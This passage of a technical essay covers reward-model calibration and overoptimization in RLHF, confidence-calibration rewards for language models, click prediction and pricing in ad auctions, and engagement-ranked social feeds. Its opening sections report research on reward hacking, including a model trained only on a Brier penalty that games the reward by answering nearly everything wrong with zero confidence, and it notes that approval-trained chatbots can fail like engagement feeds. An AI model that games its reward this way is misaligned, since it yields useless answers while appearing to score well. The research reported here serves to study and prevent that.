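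If the means were right, no penalty would be needed, because the expected reward of a policy depends only on the means. The penalty guards against means that are too high for unusual answers, since optimization tends to find those answers. It works only if the variance is well calibrated, which is hard to achieve with a handful of reward models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in a variance estimated from five reward models at about 71%.

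Too much caution also shrinks the differences between rewards. The mathematics runs used a β of 0.001. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the exact formula at that setting would turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 into rewards of 0.0023 and 0.0007. With such a small β, the penalty would need its own coefficient, separate from the KL penalty on the policy, which Hahami and colleagues note is possible. Their paper is purely theoretical.

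In experiments, penalizing uncertainty delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. A policy trained with the *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) improved for more steps than one trained with an ordinary reward model before its test results fell. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports less overoptimization from a model that builds each score from a few non-negative features and treats the features and their weights as uncertain. That design also discourages reliance on superficial features such as length, so the benefit may not come from the uncertainty estimates.

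Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, address both sharpness and calibration in safety training. They argue that safety classifiers make poor rewards because their probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, while judges that reason at length give probabilities that are too similar. They trained a reward model on the same conversations under stricter and looser versions of a safety rule, so that its score would reflect how serious a violation was. The resulting policies balanced safety and helpfulness better, and leaving out the pairs of stricter and looser rules made calibration worse. Scores near 0 and 1 are a problem when they hide differences in severity between violations, but they aren't a fault in themselves, since an exact checker gives no other scores.

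### A calibrated reward doesn't make a calibrated model

"Reward calibration" can also mean training a model so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A reward can be perfectly calibrated without making the model's stated confidence accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to answer questions and state its confidence. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, the model reached 63% accuracy, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.365.

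Learned reward models can make this overconfidence worse. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the scores reward models gave to the same answer with a statement of high or low confidence attached. One reward model, ArmoRM, scored the confident version of a bad answer higher in 2,598 cases and the doubtful version higher in 374. They then fine-tuned reward models to give higher scores to good answers stated with high confidence and bad answers stated with low confidence. On grade-school mathematics, Llama3-8B trained with such a reward model had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than with ordinary PPO, and accuracy 2.7 points higher.

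Where correct answers are available, the reward can include a Brier penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which a model that states confidence $q$ earns

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\big(q-\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This maximum increases with $p$, so the model also earns more by being right more often. In the Qwen 2.5 3B experiment, adding this penalty cut the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.042 with no loss of accuracy.

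Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, provided the model reports zero confidence in it. The model trained this way had a calibration error of only 0.005 but answered almost every question incorrectly.

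## Advertising auctions, where predictions must both rank and price

Overestimating every answer's reward by the same amount doesn't affect best-of-n or GRPO, but it does matter in an advertising auction, where the score affects prices. The score is a predicted click-through rate, the chance that a user who sees an ad will click on it. The order of the predictions helps determine which ad appears, and their values can affect how much a buyer bids and pays. The true reward here is the actual click rate, whether or not clicks are a good goal.

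### What doubling does to a bid

In the earlier auction example, buyers bid per click, and a factor common to all predictions canceled out of the price. It doesn't cancel when buyers bid per view. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes per-view buying through a company called a demand-side platform, which represents many advertisers. The platform predicts the click rate of each of their ads, picks the most promising one and sends an exchange a bid based on that ad's predicted value.

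Suppose a platform has two ads with true click rates of 2% and 1%, and a click on either is worth \$2. Showing the better ad once is then worth 4 cents. The exchange charges the winner the highest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 cents.

| Predictions | Ad chosen | Bid | Auctions won | Average price per view | Profit per 100 auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | Better one | 2¢ | 20% | 1¢ | \$0.60 |
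| Correct | Better one | 4¢ | 40% | 2¢ | \$0.80 |
| Doubled | Better one | 8¢ | 80% | 4¢ | \$0.00 |
| Tripled | Better one | 12¢ | 100% | 5¢ | −\$1.00 |

The platform picks the right ad in every row. But doubling the predictions removes the whole profit, because the extra auctions the platform wins all cost more than the view is worth. Halving them removes only a quarter of the profit. If the exchange charged winners their own bids, the platform with doubled predictions would pay 8 cents for every view worth 4 cents.

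The level of the predictions also affects which ad wins, because auctions where advertisers bid per click rank ads by bid times predicted click rate. *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three ads. The last two columns below add a predictor that squares every click rate.

| Ad | Click rate | Bid per click | Value per view | Squared prediction | Resulting score |
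|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | \$10.00 | \$1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | \$2.00 | \$0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.9 | \$0.50 | \$0.45 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The squared predictions rank the click rates perfectly, but the auction now shows C, the least valuable ad. A perfect ranking of click rates is therefore not enough even to choose the right winner, which requires the correct order after the predictions are multiplied by the bids.

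Lyu and colleagues prove that a predictor that gets this order right maximizes the total value of the ads shown. They therefore train on pairs of ads, with larger penalties for misordering pairs that differ more in value. But the seller's revenue also depends on the size of the predictions, so they add an ordinary classification loss to keep that size accurate.

### Pointwise and pairwise losses

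The usual way to train a click predictor is with a pointwise loss, which grades each prediction on its own. If the model gives an ad the score $s$, the predicted click rate is $p=\sigma(s)$ and the loss is

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this loss with respect to $s$ is $p-y$. Training therefore keeps moving the scores of any group of ads it can shift together until their average prediction equals their click rate. This makes the predictions roughly calibrated.

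A pairwise loss compares an ad $i$ that the user clicked with an ad $j$ that the user didn't, and a listwise loss compares the clicked ad with the whole list:

$$-\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The pairwise loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. It depends only on the gaps between scores, so it doesn't determine their overall level. If two ads have scores of −3 and −4, the logistic function turns them into click rates of 4.7% and 1.8%. Adding 4 to both scores doesn't change the loss, but it raises the predicted click rates to 73% and 50%.

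A perfect predictor would minimize both the pointwise and the pairwise loss. If clicks are independent, the best gap between two ads' scores under the pairwise loss is the difference between their log-odds of a click, and minimizing the pointwise loss produces the same gap. The losses lead to different models because real models are imperfect. Much of the variation in clicks comes from differences between users, websites and times of day. Learning those differences improves the pointwise loss but doesn't help to choose among the ads for one view. Comparing ads that the same user saw in one session removes these differences, so training can improve only the comparisons that matter for the order.

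### Alibaba's two outputs

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, describe a method called JRC that Alibaba uses for display advertising. The model gives each ad $x$ two numbers, $t_1(x)$ for a click and $t_0(x)$ for no click, and predicts

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(t_1(x)-t_0(x)\big)$$

Training combines the pointwise loss on $p$ with a listwise loss. If the user clicked the ad, the listwise loss compares its $t_1$ with the $t_1$ of every ad in the session. If the user didn't click it, the loss makes the same comparison with $t_0$:

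$$-\log\frac{e^{t_y(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{t_y(x')}}$$

To see why these losses are compatible, suppose an ad's true click rate is $q(x)$. Within a session, the listwise loss is lowest when $e^{t_1}$ is proportional to $q$ and $e^{t_0}$ is proportional to $1-q$. Subtracting gives

$$t_1(x)-t_0(x)=\log\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}+\text{a constant for the session}$$

The listwise loss determines the gaps between ads' scores but not the constant added to all of them, which the pointwise loss sets to zero. With a single output, an ordinary listwise loss would push scores toward $\log q$ plus a constant, where $q$ is the click probability, while the pointwise loss would push them toward the log-odds. These targets conflict slightly, but they are almost equal when clicks are rare. Sheng and colleagues object to adding losses on a single output because its meaning becomes unclear. This objection seems weaker for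 the pairwise loss, which pushes scores toward the same gaps as the pointwise loss.

They trained five versions of a click predictor on 1.8 billion ad views from one day of Alibaba's logs and tested them on 30 million views from the next day. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that an ad a user clicked scores higher than one they didn't click, averaged over users.

| Training loss | Ranking accuracy | Predicted clicks ÷ actual clicks | Calibration error (ECE) |
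|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.6642 | 1.12 | 0.0021 |
| Pairwise (RankNet) | 0.6710 | 25.0 | 0.4517 |
| Listwise (ListNet) | 0.6714 | 27.2 | 0.4884 |
| Pointwise plus pairwise | 0.6673 | 1.13 | 0.0024 |
| JRC | 0.6705 | 1.10 | 0.0018 |

JRC kept 88% of the listwise model's improvement in ranking and had the lowest calibration error. Adding the pairwise loss to the pointwise loss kept less than half of the pairwise model's improvement. Even JRC predicted 10% too many clicks. Its ECE was only 0.0018 because ECE is an absolute difference, which is small when clicks are rare, but a buyer who bids per view would still overbid by 10%.

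Which ads JRC compared mattered as much as its two outputs. When it compared ads across a whole training batch instead of within a user's session, ranking accuracy fell to 0.6654 and predicted clicks rose to 1.16 times actual clicks. This supports the idea that pairwise and listwise losses help by removing differences between users.

On a public dataset from the shopping site Taobao, JRC improved both ranking and calibration. On Avazu, a public dataset of mobile ads, it ranked better than the pointwise model but had a higher calibration error (0.0065 against 0.0042). Avazu lacks user information, so JRC had to compare ads across batches.

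Alibaba then tested JRC against its existing pointwise model for five days in May 2022, with users assigned at random. The click-through rate rose by 4.4% and revenue per thousand views by 2.4%, which means revenue per click fell by about 2%. Both ranking and calibration had changed, so the test can't show which produced the gains.

### Adjusting the level after ranking

Developers can also train a model to rank, then adjust its scores afterward to match click rates. Older corrections apply the same curve to every score. A single curve can't correct for an arbitrary constant that differs between sessions, because the same score then corresponds to different click rates in different sessions.

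Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, use a neural network that can learn a different curve for each combination of features $x$, such as properties of the user and the item. The network computes

$$U(s,x)=\beta+\int_0^{\log\frac{s}{1-s}}h(t,x)\,dt$$

and converts the result to a probability. Here $s$ is the original prediction, $\beta$ is a constant, and the network's design keeps $h$ positive. $U$ therefore always rises with $s$ when the features stay the same. The training loss includes a term that groups predictions of similar size and penalizes the squared gap between each group's average prediction and its click rate.

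Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, uses the method in its video search, where Bai and colleagues report improvements in several business metrics. The method's guarantee about order does not stop two items with different features from changing places, so the network can correct ranking mistakes but can also introduce new ones.

*CaliCausalRank* (2026) instead builds calibration into the training of an ad-ranking model. On Avazu, it reports a ranking score (AUC) of 0.7934 and a calibration error of 0.0289, against 0.7867 and 0.0423 for the best alternative. However, its baselines look unusually badly calibrated. Its DeepFM baseline, a standard network, had an AUC of 0.7623 and a calibration error of 0.0756. Sheng and colleagues trained DeepFM on Avazu with the plain pointwise loss and got almost the same AUC, 0.7620, with a calibration error of only 0.0042. The two papers may have split the data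 or binned the predictions differently, but the gap is too large to take the reported calibration improvement at face value.

### The chosen ad tends to be an overestimated one

Even a predictor with no systematic error gives predictions that are too high for the ads it selects. Fan and colleagues call this maximization bias and illustrate it with two ads that both have a true click rate of 0.5. A model predicts 0.4 or 0.6 for each ad, independently and with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The platform chooses the ad with the higher prediction. That prediction is 0.4 only if both are 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is

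$$\tfrac34\times0.6+\tfrac14\times0.4=0.55$$

With ten such ads, the average prediction for the chosen one would be 0.5998, though its true rate would still be 0.5.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate averages 0.85.

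The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but less quickly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding an error in their simulation. The table shows results for three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overestimate | Figure first published |
|---|---|---|---|
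| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With a gap of 2, the choice is nearly always right, but the estimate is noticeably too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The optimizer's decisions aren't bad, but a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic. This error doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the decision, but in an auction that also uses the estimate as a bid, the bid will be too high.

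### How the curse changes prices

A buyer who bids the predicted value of each view overpays, since its chosen ads have inflated predictions. In an auction with bids per click, the same bias makes the winner pay too little. Suzumura and Abe (2022), in *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising*, start from the formula for the winner's price per click:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{bid}_2\times\hat p_2}{\hat p_1}$$

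Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the predicted click rates of the winner and the runner-up. An error common to both cancels, but selection inflates the winner's prediction more than the runner-up's. In the two-ad example with equal bids of \$1, the right price is \$1. Half the time, one prediction is 0.6 and the other is 0.4, so the winner pays only \$0.67. The rest of the time the winner pays \$1, so the average price is \$0.83.

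Suzumura and Abe simulated a more realistic case, in which the platform estimates each click rate by counting clicks. When two ads each had a true click rate of 5% and 5,000 past views, the winner's price was 6.6% too low on average. With 20,000 views, it was 3.4% too low. When the true rates were 5% and 4%, the bias disappeared because the ad with the higher rate almost always won despite errors in the estimates.

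They then ran a four-week test at Yahoo Japan, where a few ads were chosen at random for comparison. When click rates were estimated from each ad's own click count, the ratio of predicted to actual clicks was 25% higher for winning ads than for randomly chosen ones. A machine-learning model trained on all the ads together reduced this gap to 16%. Suzumura and Abe call this a drastic reduction, though about two-thirds of the bias remained. The total value of clicks to advertisers, measured by their bids, rose 4.3% and the amount they paid rose 5.9%, as one would expect if the new model both chose better ads and discounted prices less.

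### Unbiased predictions need not be calibrated

In the two-ad example, the model is unbiased but not calibrated. The two conditions average over different things. Let $\hat p$ be the prediction and $q$ the true click rate. Then

$$\text{unbiased: }\ \mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid\text{ad}]=q(\text{ad}),\qquad\qquad\text{calibrated: }\ \mathbb{E}[q\mid\hat p=s]=s$$

A model is unbiased if its predictions for each ad, averaged over repeated training runs, equal that ad's true rate. Calibration instead requires that the ads given any one score have an average true rate equal to that score. Here, the ads predicted at 0.6 and the ads predicted at 0.4 both have a true rate of 0.5, so the only calibrated version of this score assigns 0.5 to every ad.

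The flat score gives the correct value for the chosen ad, consistent with the earlier result that a score calibrated on the candidates stays calibrated when ads are selected by score alone. It has no variance, but this loses no information because all the differences in the original score were noise. Random errors make an unbiased score more spread out than the true click rates, whereas a calibrated score is at most as spread out as those rates.

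### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is to move every estimate toward the average, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Let $\mu$ be the average click rate over all the ads and $\lambda$ the reliability, the share of the predictions' variance that comes from real differences between ads. If true rates and errors are normally distributed, the earlier formula for a noisy proxy gives the expected true rate of an ad with prediction $\hat p$:

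$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid\hat p]=\mu+\lambda(\hat p-\mu)$$

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. The formula also gives the size of the curse. Suppose the platform picks the highest of $N$ predictions. That prediction exceeds the average by $m_N$ standard deviations, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A share $1-\lambda$ of the lead is error. If the errors have variance $V$, the predictions have variance $V/(1-\lambda)$, so the average overestimate is

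$$(1-\lambda)\,m_N\sqrt{\frac{V}{1-\lambda}}=m_N\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}$$

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses this formula for model selection and best-of-n as well as for auctions.

Suppose ads have an average click rate of 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and predictions have random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The reliability is then 0.8. Among 100 ads, the one with the highest prediction has, on average, a predicted rate of 5.80% but a true rate of 5.24%, so a buyer who bids on the prediction would overbid by 11%. With 1,000 ads, the predicted rate is 6.62%, the true rate is 5.90%, and the overbid is 12%. Shrinking the 5.80% prediction by the formula gives $3+0.8\times2.80=5.24\%$, which matches the true rate.

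If all predictions are equally reliable, shrinkage keeps their order, but a platform knows much more about some ads than others. Suppose a new ad has a prediction of 8% with a reliability of 0.2, and an established ad has a prediction of 5% with a reliability of 0.9. Shrinkage turns these into 4.0% and 4.8%, which moves the established ad ahead, so correcting the level of the predictions also improves the ranking.

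### Measuring the noise by training twice

Fan and colleagues developed a version of shrinkage for large advertising systems. Developers often correct predictions with labeled data, but the labels come only from ads that the platform has shown, while the predictor has to choose among many it hasn't. Their method needs no labels for those candidates. It trains the same model twice, either on resampled data or with different random starting points, and measures how much the two disagree. It then estimates

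$$\lambda=1-\frac{\text{average variance between training runs}}{\text{variance across candidate ads}}$$

and moves each prediction's log-odds toward the average log-odds, keeping a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance. For a large pool of ads like those in the two-ad example, the two variances are equal, so $\lambda$ is 0 and every prediction becomes 0.5.

The method averages the disagreement between two training runs over all the candidates, since two runs are far too few to estimate the uncertainty of one prediction. This doubles the compute needed for training but adds none when serving ads. Every ad has the same $\lambda$, so the ranking stays the same and the method can't demote a new ad whose prediction is especially unreliable.

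Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on Criteo, a public dataset of ad clicks, using a neural network from Meta. They also combined it with Platt scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never decreases. The table shows the error on the 10% of ads with the highest predictions. Excess is the percentage by which predicted clicks exceeded actual ones.

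| Predictions | Excess before | Excess after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 7.34% | 0.62% | 0.0425 | 0.0334 |
| Criteo | 3.94% | −0.47% | 0.0271 | 0.0208 |
| Criteo, Platt scaling | 1.80% | 0.91% | 0.0121 | 0.0092 |
| Criteo, isotonic regression | 1.75% | 0.85% | 0.0126 | 0.0101 |

The correction removed nearly all the excess when used alone, and about half of what remained after the standard methods. The ECE fell by only 20 to 24%, so many of the remaining errors cancel in the total. Some are probably sampling noise, especially in the simulation, where the selected group contains only 3,000 ads. Platt scaling followed by the correction gave the lowest ECE.

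On Criteo, the two networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples. Their disagreement therefore does not reflect errors that both learned from that limited data. If both overrate the same ads, the method detects no noise and does not correct the error.

### Recalibration that changes which ads appear

McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, prove that repeatedly correcting predictions against clicks on the ads a platform shows can fail even with unlimited data, because each correction changes which ads appear. In their setting, an existing predictor sorts ads into a limited number of score levels, and a fixed rule then assigns one predicted click rate to each level.

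In the simplest example, two ads for the same search have the same score level. One has a click rate of 0.7 and a bid of 4, and the other has a click rate of 0.1 and a bid of 2. Showing an ad costs 1, so the auction shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least 1.

| Predicted click rate | Ads shown | Actual click rate | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None | | 0 |
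| From 0.25 to just under 0.5 | The better ad | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 or more | Both | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Whenever the platform shows ads, the click rate differs from its prediction. If it predicts 0.4, only the better ad appears, and the click rate is 0.7. Raising the prediction to 0.7 brings in the worse ad, and the click rate falls to 0.4. Repeated recalibration therefore alternates between 0.4 and 0.7 forever.

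The prediction of 0.4 is the average click rate of the two candidates, so it is calibrated on the pool. It also produces the most value, although it is far too low for the selected ad. The earlier result about calibrated scores doesn't apply here because it requires selection to depend on the score alone. Here selection also depends on the bids, and the better ad has the higher bid.

Even when a calibrated prediction exists, it may be a poor one. McMahan and Muralidharan give another example in which all the ads again share one score level. With 100 ads in each of its two large groups, it looks like this:

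| Ads | Click rate | Bid | Prediction needed to show them | Value minus cost, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.56 | −1 |

With a prediction of 0.54, the auction shows the first two groups and produces a value of 90. Their actual click rate is 0.995, so recalibration raises the prediction to 0.995. The useless ads then appear too, which lowers the value to −10 and the click rate to exactly 0.5. Recalibrating to 0.5 leaves only the first ad, whose click rate is 0.5. The prediction is now perfectly calibrated but produces no value. Calibrating on the candidates wouldn't have helped either, because the average click rate of the whole pool is also 0.5.

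The same problems can arise when only one ad can appear. Finding the most valuable rule is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large case.

McMahan and Muralidharan also show that the conflict disappears if neither the bid nor the search contains any information about click rates beyond the score. Predicting the average click rate at each score level is then both calibrated on the ads shown and the most valuable rule. They consider this condition strong but not unrealistic, since click predictors already use the search as an input and advertisers know less about click rates than the platform does. A platform can test whether the condition holds with randomized experiments that change the mix of ads.

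### Calibrating after the filters

In modern systems, several filters remove ads before the auction, and each may use information that the score lacks. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a score at Microsoft Ads. The score predicts whether an ad meets fixed criteria for relevance to a search, rather than whether a user will click, so they could label ads at every stage, including ads that no user saw.

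Let $A$ be 1 if an ad survives the filters, let $Y$ be 1 if it is relevant, and let $S$ be its score. The average error among survivors with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y-S\mid A=1,S]=\mathbb{E}[Y-S\mid S]+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,A\mid S)}{\Pr(A=1\mid S)}$$

The last term is zero if an ad's survival depends only on its score. Suppose half of the ads with a score of 0.8 are relevant 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, so the score is calibrated. If the filters instead keep a quarter of the better half and three-quarters of the worse half, the surviving ads are relevant only 75% of the time.

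In the two regions that Somani and colleagues studied, the calibration error rose from 0.016 and 0.019 when the model produced its scores to 0.078 and 0.081 just before the auction. The ads that passed the filters were 7.3 and 7.8 percentage points less relevant than their scores implied. Almost all of this gap came from how the filters selected among ads with similar scores, so recalibrating the model's original output would not have removed it.

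The remedy was to fit an isotonic curve to about 500,000 labeled ads that had survived the filters and apply it just before the auction. In a 20-day test on 5% of searches, this reduced the calibration error at that stage by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The platform showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer ads, respectively, mainly because irrelevant ones no longer passed its quality threshold. The click-through rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and revenue didn't change significantly.

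Fitting the curve before the auction weakens the loop that McMahan and Muralidharan described, because the data include ads that would have lost. Somani and colleagues still recommend refitting the curve periodically as the filters and the mix of ads change.

They also simulated filters on public data to test the explanation. On a Criteo dataset, the filter kept the 10% of ads it rated most likely to lead to a purchase. When the filter and the click predictor used the same information, the calibration error on the ads it kept was 0.009, compared with 0.006 after random selection. When the filter also used information that the predictor lacked, the error was 0.069, and refitting on the ads it kept reduced the error to 0.007.

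## Feeds and chatbots trained on engagement and approval

In the auction examples, the true reward was the click rate, so a predictor that matched the observed clicks was right by definition. Social-media feeds use the same kind of predictor to choose posts that people are supposed to want. A feed's predictions of clicks and replies can be sharp and perfectly calibrated, yet the feed can still show posts its users would rather not see. Chatbots trained on users' approval can fail in the same way.

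### How a feed adds up engagement

For each candidate post, the platform predicts the probability $p_k$ of several kinds of engagement and ranks posts by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking formula used ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early short-video systems combined engagement signals using hand-made sums or products, while later ones learned the weights.

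*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The table shows how this weighting affects two invented posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score with replies × 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
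| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Insult to a politician | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

If every probability is exactly right, the score is a calibrated forecast of weighted engagement, and it differs widely between the two posts. Only the weights reflect a judgment about what users want, and here they rank the insult first.

A weighted sum also depends on the level of each prediction, as an auction does. If the platform's reply predictions were all ten times too low, the photo would come first, with a score of 0.227 against 0.131. A calibration error can therefore cancel out a badly chosen weight.

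### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter users wanted the posts the ranking chose for them. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

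Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility toward the opposing side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological timeline, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

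| Rating | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

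Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline increased the time people spent on the platform. However, users wanted the tweets it showed them only slightly more than those in the chronological timeline, and wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones.

The comparison covers the first ten tweets at one moment, and rating each tweet in a survey differs from scrolling past it. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also caution that the effects on readers' feelings may not last. They cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking and found no significant effect on polarization up to three months later.

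### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the same ratings. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. The timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

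However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because the timeline showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's. People may sincerely want a feed that flatters their own side, so stated preferences are also an imperfect target if the aim includes healthier public debate.

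A score with only three values produces many ties among 20 tweets. The researchers first broke ties at random, then in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side. The second method greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more of their own side. The flat score was useful here because its ties left room for a second goal.

This part of the study was exploratory, and it gave stated preferences an advantage that no platform has. The timeline used each person's actual answer about each tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict the answers. But a platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find civil ones from the other side.

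### Why engagement and values diverge

Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause in users' own behavior. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American X users and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or personal freedom. They analyzed only posts from accounts the user followed, so the results reflect X's choices among those posts. The values in this pool correlated with the users' own stated values at 0.30, but the values that X's ranking amplified correlated with them at −0.15.

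Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies matched them barely or not at all, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but if each reply counted 27 times and everything else once, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score.

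The proposed explanation is a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the ranking then shows them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues did not test this causally, and their data on individual engagement include only 961 actions by 149 people. Much more data support the mismatch between amplified and stated values, and a second study found it again for Democrats (−0.20) but not for Republicans (0.04).

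Engagement can also look like a better proxy than it is, because active users do more of everything. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied which actions on Pinterest preceded a change from occasional to regular use. Days with unusually many clicks seemed to predict the change, but the relationship turned negative when the researchers measured clicks per item shown, relative to each user's usual rate. Saving items predicted the change under both measures. Regular use is itself a form of engagement, so these results help predict who will return, but not necessarily who is satisfied.

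### Surveys cost sharpness

Platforms can ask people directly whether they are satisfied, but few answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those viewers respond, which amounts to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

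In ordinary training, billions of clicks would outweigh these survey answers, so the Kuaishou system learns from them in a small, separate set of parameters. A loss modeled on DPO then adjusts the main ranking, most strongly for pairs of videos that the survey model separates more clearly than the main model does. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

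Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's previous rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. The published accuracy figures imply that about 39% of all the rated videos matched, so the rules did little better than picking videos at random. A model trained on survey answers raised agreement to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%.

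Another project at Meta shows most clearly what platforms give up in sharpness. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. From 63,708 answers, they trained a model to predict the probability $\hat p$ of a positive answer. Their ranking adds the following amount to each video's ordinary score, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants:

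$$\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\hat p>0.76\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }0.38\le\hat p\le0.76\\[2pt] -b\,(0.38-\hat p) & \text{if }\hat p<0.38\end{cases}$$

Videos with predictions of 40% and 75% get the same adjustment, and so do videos at 77% and 99%. The survey model therefore has no influence on most comparisons between reasonably good videos, and the ordinary score determines their order. The researchers chose the cutoffs so that 80% of the boosted videos would actually get a positive answer and 60% of the demoted ones a negative answer. They gave up sharpness in the middle because the predictions there were too uncertain to act on. They also dropped neutral answers from the training data because they made the model worse at telling positive from negative.

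Over 14 days, reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. The question also covers returning to the platform, which is closer to what Meta wants than satisfaction is, and people can expect to return to things they regret watching.

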